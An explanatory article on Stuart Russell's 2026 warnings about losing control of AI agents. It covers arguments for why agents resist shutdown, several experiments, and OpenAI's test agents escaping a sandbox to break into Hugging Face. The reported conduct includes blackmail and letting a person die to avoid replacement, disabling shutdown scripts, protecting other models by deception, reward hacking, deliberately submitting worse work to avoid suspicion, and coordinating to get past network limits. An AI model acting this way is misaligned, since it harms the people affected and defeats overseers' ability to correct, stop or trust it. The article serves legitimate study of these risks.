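# Stuart Russell's warning of a "significant loss of control" over AI agents

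## What did Stuart Russell warn of in November 2026?

In November 2026 the Hindustan Times, an Indian daily newspaper, quoted Stuart Russell as warning of a "significant loss of control" over AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software such as a browser or terminal. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, though definitions differ on whether the loss has to last. Russell is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook.

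Air Mail traced Russell's warnings about AI back to the 1990s, when he was already calling it both an opportunity and a threat. His 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, has "the problem of control" in its subtitle. By 2026 he could also point to things that AI agents had done.

### How companies build and test agents

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text. Developers first train the model by imitation learning, in which it processes enormous amounts of human writing and learns to reproduce it. In a written statement for the US Senate, Russell noted that this stage gives the model no specific objective. He still expected it to pick up "human-like objectives", and added that nobody can determine what they are or when they might take effect.

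The next step is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward. A coding model might attempt the same problem hundreds of times and earn a reward whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. Developers choose the checks but don't specify how the model should pass them. To turn the model into an agent, they connect it to tools and let it work in a loop, sometimes for days, taking an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action.

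Building AI systems this way allows for misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A mundane example is a coding agent that deletes the check its program keeps failing, and so gets the reward without fixing the bug.

Companies look for such behaviour in evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, usually before release. An evaluation of hacking skill has to give the agent something to hack, so developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems. They also place safeguards around models in public use, meaning filters and monitoring that block or detect harmful actions. Testers often switch these safeguards off to see what the model can do without them, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection.

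### The headline of 26 November

The phrase comes from the headline of Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), which also includes the claim that Russell's warning about AI agents "rings true". The article ran with a photograph of Russell at the newspaper's Leadership Summit in New Delhi that month. The headline attributes the quoted phrase to Russell but doesn't include where or when he said it. The summit is the most likely occasion, but the photograph is the only evidence for it. The newspaper's reports from the summit lead with a different remark, and Russell gave at least one other interview around the same time.

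The phrase "significant loss of control" has no verb, so it could be a checkable claim that the loss has already happened or a forecast that it will. Russell made both kinds of statement during 2026, so his other statements don't settle which he meant here.

The rest of the headline and the summary under it are the newspaper's own words. It says Russell asks who stays in control as agents gain autonomy. The answer, that it "may be no one", is the Hindustan Times' reading of some research, for which the summary gives no title or author. So is the judgement that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, "have already crossed the line". The newspaper tagged the article with the name of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, so it is clear enough which events it meant. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) summarised them in August in *AISN #79*,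 which says that agents from both companies had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other firms.

"Crossed the line" fairly describes breaking into someone else's servers, but "no one is in control" is a much stronger claim, since a company can fail to prevent a break-in and still be able to shut down the agent responsible. The newspaper had been more careful ten days earlier. The caption to its editorial on the summit, Hindustan Times' *AI sparks hope, fear across fields* (2026), said that company design choices and government laws "will decide how much control humanity keeps", which presumes that humanity still has some.

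### What Russell told the summit about self-preservation

The summit remarks that made the news on the day, 14 November, were about AI self-preservation. According to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026), Russell argued that because developers train AI systems on data from humans, the systems could also learn "self-preservation" and take "pre-emptive" actions against people. According to a second report 24 minutes later, Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he said this instinct would give AI systems a reason to act first against people if they faced a general threat.

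The first headline used "could" and the second used "is". Only "could" fits Russell's argument, which is roughly as follows. Human writing is full of people who try to stay alive, and who sometimes strike before a danger reaches them. A model that imitates human writing well will have learnt that pattern. If the model is then used in an agent with tools and comes across a plan to shut it down, it may act on the pattern instead of only writing about it.

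The first steps are hard to dispute, but people will disagree about the last one. Human writing also includes many people who accept dismissal, obey orders or give up their lives for others, and imitation alone doesn't determine which examples a model will follow in a given situation. Later training can push it toward self-preservation or away from it. Russell told the Senate that nobody can tell which objectives a model has absorbed. This supports a warning that self-preservation might be among them, but not a claim that it already is. That claim would require experiments on actual models, and the newspaper's accounts of the session mention none.

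The argument also differs from the one that made Russell well known, in which a machine resists being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off. That older argument doesn't depend on human data. If either is right, capable agents may come to resist shutdown. Cleaner training data might help with the problem the newer argument describes, but it would do nothing about the older one.

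### The Estonian interview

Russell was more concrete about agents in an interview with ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarised it in English on 8 November, six days before the summit reports.

Russell told ERR that a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents would be difficult to build but necessary. It would have to rely on a cryptographically protected secret code that a dangerous model could neither crack nor disable, and that would remain if the model copied itself. The last requirement matters most because an ordinary off switch stops only one program on one machine. An agent that had already copied itself to a rented server elsewhere would keep running. The mechanism Russell described has yet to be built, so he evidently doesn't think the existing ways of stopping agents are good enough.

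He also warned that agents could steal insider information and trade on it, which in the worst case could contribute to a global financial crash. In his view, agents have so far made only naive attempts to hide such thefts, but they could learn to hide them well over time. If people mostly detect the clumsy cases, a fall in detected thefts could mean either that agents are stealing less or that they are hiding it better.

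The interview's headline came from Russell's warning about open-weight models, which is separate from his warning about agents. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that training produces. Russell warned that within a year such models could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people, since users can remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. Because nobody can contain the software once it is released, he suggested building a security lock into the chips. The developer loses control in the everyday sense that it can't recall the model, but a person is still directing the AI system, and it does what that person wants. The warning about agents concerns systems that *no* person is directing. The two dangers need different defences, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

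A few weeks earlier, ERR had published the opposite view in *Dan Bogdanov* (2026). Bogdanov, who directs the information security institute at the Estonian company Cybernetica, dismissed talk of AI breaking into computer systems on its own as a smokescreen. He argued that it served stock-market interests and hid more mundane cyber and economic risks that were gradually growing.

Bogdanov has a point about incentives, because an AI company that reports its model as alarmingly capable is also advertising it. That is a good reason to check the company's account against the victim's, but another firm was still broken into. Bogdanov and Russell are also closer on economic risk than the headlines suggest, since insider trading by software is a very mundane kind of cybercrime.

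### How the wording changed during 2026

Russell had been issuing warnings all year, though his alarm did not grow steadily. In a January interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he wanted companies to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He conceded that "safe" is hard to define for AI but fairly simple to define for an aeroplane.

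In February, Russell switched to the present tense. NDTV's *We Are Losing Control* reported that he told a summit in Delhi, "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control." This is his most direct statement on record about the present, though he qualified it with "seem". As evidence, he cited an agent's attack on a software developer and the emails he receives from AI systems that claim to be conscious and demand rights. He called this "spontaneous behaviour" and found it unsurprising, since even the creators of these systems don't understand them.

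The emails are weak evidence, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write such a letter or instruct an agent to campaign for its rights, and the recipient can't tell whether someone did. Russell also made a stronger point that doesn't depend on where the emails came from. He cited Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines could one day "outstrip our feeble powers", and observed that humanity still doesn't know how it would stay in charge.

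During the same visit, Russell also urged governments to look at the risks and set an acceptable level for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Around then, Fortune's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026) reported his warning that the race between companies could end in human extinction.

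Later in February, Russell spoke in Paris at a conference of UNESCO and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, of which he is president. He described "flashing warning signals" that should prompt policymakers to act, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*. He asked the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world was developing artificial general intelligence, that it had put tests in place, and that the systems started failing all of them. His examples included agents escaping, or plotting to escape, human control. The hypothetical was plainly tongue-in-cheek. Still, his wording was milder than in Delhi, because a warning signal comes before an accident.

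The most careful version of the warning came in the summer, in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. It appears in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels's write-up of a podcast conversation with Russell for the magazine Noema. Russell described a point at which an AI system is so capable that it will achieve its objectives even if people don't share them. He suggested calling this a "loss-of-control transition", after which "we no longer have a say in what happens", and added that such transitions are not sharp.

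In the quoted remarks, Russell said that a transition before this threshold has already happened, when the time left until loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If uncontrollable systems were five years away and a reliable method of control ten years away, for example, that transition would already have passed, even though people could still switch off every existing system. Gardels and the headline went further, presenting Russell's view as being that AI has already crossed the threshold itself.

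This makes the claim coherent but very hard to check, because it compares two dates that nobody knows. Russell supported it by saying that "most of the people I talk to" think the point has passed. He also said that people inside the companies admit they don't know how to solve the control problem and are "not really even working on it". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the alignment teams that OpenAI and Anthropic employ. It makes more sense as a complaint about priorities, since he said companies have to release the next version before their competitors do. But he also said that if developers work out how to build in safety from the beginning, people might coexist with such systems indefinitely and even flourish.

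### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

Russell's main example in Delhi involved Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. More facts about the case came out afterwards. Willison (2026) described how it began in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An account named crabby-rathbun submitted code for a minor speed improvement, in response to a request that the maintainers had labelled as a good first task. The code was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the submission. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his "prejudice".

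The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw. OpenClaw is free software that lets people give a language model its own accounts and leave it to work. According to NDTV, the post went through Shambaugh's past contributions and personal details and argued that he had acted out of ego, fear of competition or bias against non-human contributors. After other developers objected, the account took the post down and conceded that it had "crossed a line".

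Russell said the agent smeared Shambaugh "in revenge", and that "this was not something that any human being told him to do". Revenge is an interpretation, since a language model trained on thousands of aggrieved posts by people whose work was rejected can produce another one without holding a grudge. That no human told the agent to do it is a factual claim, but nobody outside could verify it when the post appeared.

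In a follow-up to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it very unlikely that a person was typing everything by hand, but it doesn't rule out a single instruction at the start or one message in the eighth hour, and Shambaugh himself wrote that the operator's role was still unclear. Gizmodo was more sceptical because an earlier entry on the agent's blog looked like a fill-in-the-blanks template, as if someone had told it to blog about its work. Even if someone had, that wouldn't show that they told it to attack a named person.

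In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. They apologised and said they had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it was published. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator kept switching between models from several providers, so that no single company had the full picture of what the agent was doing. They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

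The operator's story matches Russell's, but it comes from an unnamed person with an obvious interest in playing down their part. Shambaugh, whom Slashdot quoted, eventually put the chance that a human had been posing as an AI at 5%. He thought it most likely that the agent researched, wrote and uploaded the piece on its own, and that its "soul" document, the file that sets out an OpenClaw agent's character, had been "primed for drama". He guessed that the operator was then too interested in the outcome to stop the agent.

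By that account, Russell was probably right that no human ordered the attack, but "spontaneous" was too strong, since a human had given the agent its temperament. Shambaugh called the episode "misaligned AI behavior in the wild", which seems fair if the operator really did want only code contributions. It is a poor example of people being unable to stop an agent, because the operator could have ended it at any moment and chose not to. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent had its own accounts and could publish whatever it produced.

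## Why does Russell expect capable agents to escape control?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that any capable machine with a fixed objective will tend to resist shutdown. In 2026 he added that when companies train language models, rewards may teach a model to reach its goal by any route that works, and human writing may teach it to try to survive. These three arguments rest on different premises, and some have much better evidence than others. People often conflate them because each could end with an agent that nobody can stop.

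### The fixed-objective argument

*Human Compatible* starts from the usual way of building AI systems, in which people specify an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. But nobody can write down everything people care about. Suppose a company tells a machine to run a data centre as cheaply as possible, and the objective doesn't mention the river that cools the data centre. If warming the river by a degree saves a few cents, the machine will do it, and it will keep warming the river as long as that saves money, because the objective gives the river no weight. A more capable machine makes this worse, because it will find savings that a weaker one would miss.

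Russell argues that a capable machine will anticipate that people may try to switch it off if they notice it causing harm. His example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it's switched off. The robot therefore has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Staying on becomes an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps to achieve another.

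Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to a machine, there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first, and disabling the switch takes 2 points of effort. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 90 points on average, and disabling it is worth 98. The machine will leave the switch alone only if disabling it takes away more than 10 points, and an objective that doesn't cover the switch won't add such a penalty.

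The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result, which Thorstad sets out and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. He makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences, including that they are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). These assumptions imply that the agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it expects to do better after shutdown.

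Thorstad rejects the inference from results like this to a danger for humanity. A real agent could have many goals, and one of them might be respect for what people want, which could outweigh its interest in staying on. The danger also depends on whether an agent would resist shutdown when its actions are about to cause a catastrophe, not just whether it would resist in general, and a catastrophe would wreck many of the goals it might have. Thorstad also points out that Thornley's agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered. Agents needn't be like that. Thorstad's dog, for example, drops what it has found on a walk when asked, even though it would rather eat it.

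I think it is fair to read Thorstad as showing what the argument still needs, and not as refuting it.

Russell's argument assumes that a machine pursues an objective fairly consistently, that the objective is fixed and omits something important (including people's authority to switch the machine off), and that the machine can foresee a shutdown and do something about it. His remedy is to replace the fixed objective with uncertainty about what people want. For language models, the first assumption is the weakest, because nobody writes an objective into them. Any objectives they have must have come from training.

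### The reward argument

In Noema, Gardels summarised Russell's view that "verified rewards" drive the newest models to do whatever it takes to reach an objective. A program can give a verified reward without a human judge, for example when a model's answer to a maths problem matches the known answer. Training with these rewards strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, even if the model passed a test by exploiting a flaw in it. Such an exploit is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

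The process can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts, a model thinks about how the checking program works. Those attempts pass 60% of the time, and the rest pass 50%. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate, the share that involve thinking about the checker rises to 11.8% after one round and to about half after twelve.

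Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the mathematics is the same as in evolutionary biology. They arrived at the Price equation, whose simplest form gives the change in a trait's average level as the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. In the example, the change in the first round is 0.009 divided by 0.51, or about 1.8 percentage points. When they trained language models with a common reinforcement learning method, the equation's estimates closely tracked the actual changes in the traits.

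This makes agents harder to control only if the checks have gaps, the model finds those gaps during training, and the tendency to exploit them carries over to new tasks. The people or barriers meant to restrain the agent must also get in the way of its goal.

There is good evidence that models exploit loopholes in their training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a built-in loophole such as a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learnt to exploit these loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists ways that current models routinely try to score well, including writing the expected test answers into their code and playing down problems with their work. It also describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, which makes it much less consistent than the relentless pursuit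 in Gardels's summary.

Nothing in the Price equation favours bad habits, however. OpenAI researchers rewarded truthfulness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in realistic scenarios, and the models improved on a range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the core results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. So the reward argument depends on what companies choose to reward and how well they check it. Russell would presumably answer that they mostly reward finishing the task.

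### The imitation argument and its critics

Russell argued in Delhi that models could pick up self-preservation from human data. This argument doesn't depend on reward, but it assumes that later training doesn't remove the tendency and that a model applies human attitudes to death to its own shutdown. A model can know that people fear death, and write convincingly about it, without treating the end of a process on a server as its own death.

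Cohen and Hutter (2025) take nearly the opposite view of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments, none of them Russell's, that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one is flawed. One is the argument from deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and very differently once people are relying on it.

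Cohen and Hutter had already given a simple reason for optimism in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). An imitator aims to act like the person it learns from, so it should mostly do only what that person would do. People generally want to stay alive, and very few respond to a threat by trying to wipe out everyone else. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is therefore compatible with a good imitator showing some self-preservation.

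Cohen and Hutter disagree with Russell about how dangerous that is. Russell worries that an AI could react like a human in situations no human has faced, such as being able to copy itself to another server or learning that it will be deleted and replaced. An imitator has to extrapolate in these situations, and it might do so from people who fight back. Cohen and Hutter's title also includes the word "probably" and concerns extinction. An agent could do a great deal of damage while defending itself without coming close to causing extinction.

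They seem to have the stronger argument about pure imitation, but few of the agents that companies deploy are pure imitators. Companies add reinforcement learning partly because a system that copies people has no obvious way to become much better than them. An assurance about imitation then covers only part of the training.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

The best-known test of these ideas is a simulation that Anthropic published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the setup. The researchers had 16 models from several companies each play an email agent at a fictional firm. In many runs the agent had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Its inbox showed that an executive named Kyle planned to deactivate and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, colleagues had already tried and failed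 to change Kyle's mind.

Blackmail rates ranged from 79% to 96% across five leading models from five companies, with Claude Opus 4 at the top. In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average.

In the control runs, which had no threat of replacement or conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only misconduct was one leak of confidential information. The threat therefore did cause the blackmail, but the reason is less clear. Claude Opus 4's written reasoning in one run fits the fixed-objective argument very well: "If the wipe proceeds, I lose all ability to advance my mandate." GPT-4.5 wrote instead about the "imminent threat of termination to my existence", which sounds more like a frightened person in a story. Written reasoning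 isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an action, so neither quotation establishes why the threat led to blackmail.

Two variations provide some evidence. In one, the agents had no assigned goal and learnt that their replacement would share their goals entirely. A machine that cares only about its objective should have no reason to object, yet the rates of misconduct stayed high. That favours imitation, although Claude Opus 4 also reasoned that it couldn't verify the promise about its replacement. In the other, the agents faced no threat, but the firm's new direction conflicted with their goal and a competitor asked for confidential plans. All 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time, which an assigned goal can explain but self-preservation can't. The rates ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others.

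The main rival explanation is that the researchers' scenario read like a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a ruthless executive, and the models continued it in the predictable way. They would still be imitating, but they would be imitating a plot rather than a will to live, and the behavior might never appear in an ordinary office. Salib acknowledges that the setup left the agents few options besides accepting shutdown or harming someone. He also infers that models might behave worse in real use, because they misbehaved less when they showed evaluation awareness, meaning they suspected they were in a test. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that real offices resemble the simulated one.

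These models are now old, and not every later model showed the blackmail. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied it as one of three traits that a version of Google's Gemini had and other models did not. This version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, a later round of imitation in which a model learns from example answers, here written by a "teacher" model. They traced the blackmail largely to the teacher. Replacing the answers to certain small sets of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not.

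This is decent evidence that imitation can pass on a disposition to blackmail, and that developers can't count on filtering it out of the data. But the immediate source was another AI model, so the result doesn't show that the disposition originally came from human writing.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test that needed less staging than blackmail. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model went on to answer later questions, which it could do only by getting around the script.

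The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Nobody had told them to accept shutdown, however. The researchers then added instructions to do so, with these results:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

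Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about what the user wanted. They expanded the strengthened instructions to explain that the way to shut down was to keep calling the command for the next problem. Resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown was happening because a more capable system was going to replace the model. In its written reasoning, Gemini often treated the original notice as part of a puzzle.

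That result about replacement is hard to reconcile with a learnt survival instinct. If models had absorbed a human fear of death, telling them that someone was about to wipe them should have made them resist more. The result also seems to conflict with the Anthropic study, in which the prospect of replacement triggered blackmail, but the instructions were different. Anthropic's agents discovered the plan in someone else's email, and no user asked them to accept it, whereas the user in the maths test asked directly. The simplest reading of both results is that these models give great weight to what they take to be their instructions, and can behave badly when those instructions don't cover the situation.

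Thorstad also urges caution because the test involved one harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

That reading is too generous to the models. "I have a task, shutdown would stop me from finishing it, so I should avoid shutdown" is exactly the reasoning in Russell's coffee example, even when the goal comes from a user's prompt. The ambiguity reply does show that these models usually allow shutdown when the instruction is clear enough, though 2% is still one run in fifty. That is reassuring for a supervised maths test, but less so for agents that run for days on instructions written by people who never thought about shutdown.

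### Models that protect other models

In a 2026 working paper, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether AI models would protect models other than themselves. According to Rogelberg's Fortune article *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026), they gave seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model. All seven acted to preserve the other model. Their methods included deceiving the user, disabling the shutdown mechanism and copying the other model's weights (its parameters) elsewhere.

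The fixed-objective argument doesn't predict this, since a model can usually finish its task after another model is gone. The researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns in human data, because people protect their families and sometimes strangers. They also suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

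An aversion to harm seems a more likely explanation than solidarity. Companies train models to be careful about destructive actions, and deleting a model is destructive and hard to undo. A model could overapply that caution without any loyalty to other models. Researchers could test this by asking models to delete a valuable database or close a person's account, and seeing whether they resist as often. It also matters a great deal how often each model resisted deleting another model. Rogelberg reports that all seven did, which would be true whether it happened in 2% of runs or in 90%.

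Even so, this experiment fits the imitation argument best. Whatever the explanation, the result also points to a practical problem, because companies increasingly use one model to monitor another, and a model that tends to avoid recommending shutdowns is a poor monitor.

### Does training teach models to seek reward?

The shutdown experiments all studied finished models, so it is difficult to say what part of the training caused the behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined the training itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what its designers intend or what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

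Usually nobody can tell whether a model is following its grader or its users, because the grader rewards the intended behaviour and both kinds of model do the same thing. Telling a model in its prompt that the grader wants something else doesn't work well, since capable models may suspect a trap. So the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the copies wrote code in different styles, each matching the grader's preference in its own documents, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

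They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during training. When the researchers instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the preference changed comparatively little. Training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

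The most striking test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
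|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any invented documents, and it became honest when it came to believe that honesty would be rewarded.

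The researchers checked their method on models whose loyalties they already knew. After training gpt-oss-120b to please one party, such as users or the grader, they found the largest gap in favour of that party on short Python tasks. A version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

One doubt is that the invented documents might have been more persuasive about graders than about users in some unnoticed way, though this wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew during training. Another is that the tests covered mainly coding, where models receive the most training of this kind. The snapshots also had no safety training, so they show what reward-based training can do when nothing counteracts it, and a released model may behave differently.

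The first reported attempt to repeat the result on another model failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. The amount or variety of training may matter, and there is some theory about why.

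*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which an AI system can succeed either by learning the skills for each task separately or by working out what the grader rewards. Learning about the grader may help with every task at once, so in the model, adding more varied tasks can make reward-seeking prevail even if it was very rare at first. The model assumes that thinking about the grader gives better results on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Readers objected that it ignores how hard each skill is to learn, and that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking.

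In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more developed framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It breaks down the change in a trait during training into the separate pressures that caused it, so that researchers can measure them. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. The authors tested it on several training setups and models. If the prediction holds for the largest training runs, training on a wider range of examples, the usual remedy for a model that has learnt the wrong lesson, could make reward-seeking worse.

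It is still "far from certain" that such motives will take hold, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* puts it, partly because developers have training techniques that can make well-intentioned behaviour score nearly as well. Reward-seeking also differs from resisting shutdown. A model that cares only about its grader's approval might accept shutdown if it believed the grader would approve. The danger comes when the grader is absent, easy to fool or open to tampering. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

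### Which argument the experiments support best

The reward argument has the best experimental support, because it is the only one for which researchers have followed the tendency through training, changed its suspected cause and seen the behaviour change too. The evidence comes mainly from one family of models, and researchers failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, which is a reason not to generalise too quickly. But the routine cheating that Redwood Research describes also supports the argument, and it doesn't depend on an invented executive or a contrived threat.

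The fixed-objective argument predicts that models will avoid shutdown in order to finish a task. They sometimes do, but so far a clear instruction has usually been enough to stop them from doing so. Evidence for the imitation argument is the hardest to interpret, because almost anything a language model does could be repeating something a person once wrote. Researchers haven't run most of the tests that would distinguish a learnt survival instinct from caution, confusion or storytelling, and the result of DeepMind's replacement test was evidence against such an instinct.

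This shifts the focus of Russell's warning away from self-preservation, which made the headlines in Delhi. An agent that has learnt to get results by any available route can be hard to contain even if it doesn't fear shutdown. It only has to meet a barrier between itself and a high score, as OpenAI's agents may have done in July before they broke into Hugging Face.

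## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. They copied private data and gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. No human had told them to attack the company. They were taking a test of hacking skill, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the program they thought would grade it.

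The fullest accounts of the incident are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced its report with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both reports use "believed" and "wanted" as shorthand for what the agents wrote in their reasoning as they worked.

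### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test so that it could measure its models' full ability.

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a package store inside OpenAI's network. The store, which many agents shared, was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages.

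According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in all, some with budgets large enough to keep them running for days.

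Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI for leaving out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The omission is less serious because a careless prompt seems unlikely to explain the attack. METR found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and then put enormous effort into getting around it.

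### Two months of warnings

The trouble started in training on 8 May, when an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to get onto the internet through the package store. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others soon found such notes and began leaving their own.

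By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using tips from this improvised message board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

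The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that the store went down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a rebuilt version, which wiped the messages. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI mostly accepts that, but says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. By OpenAI's own account, its responders had already identified a message board on 27 June, so what they knew didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart.

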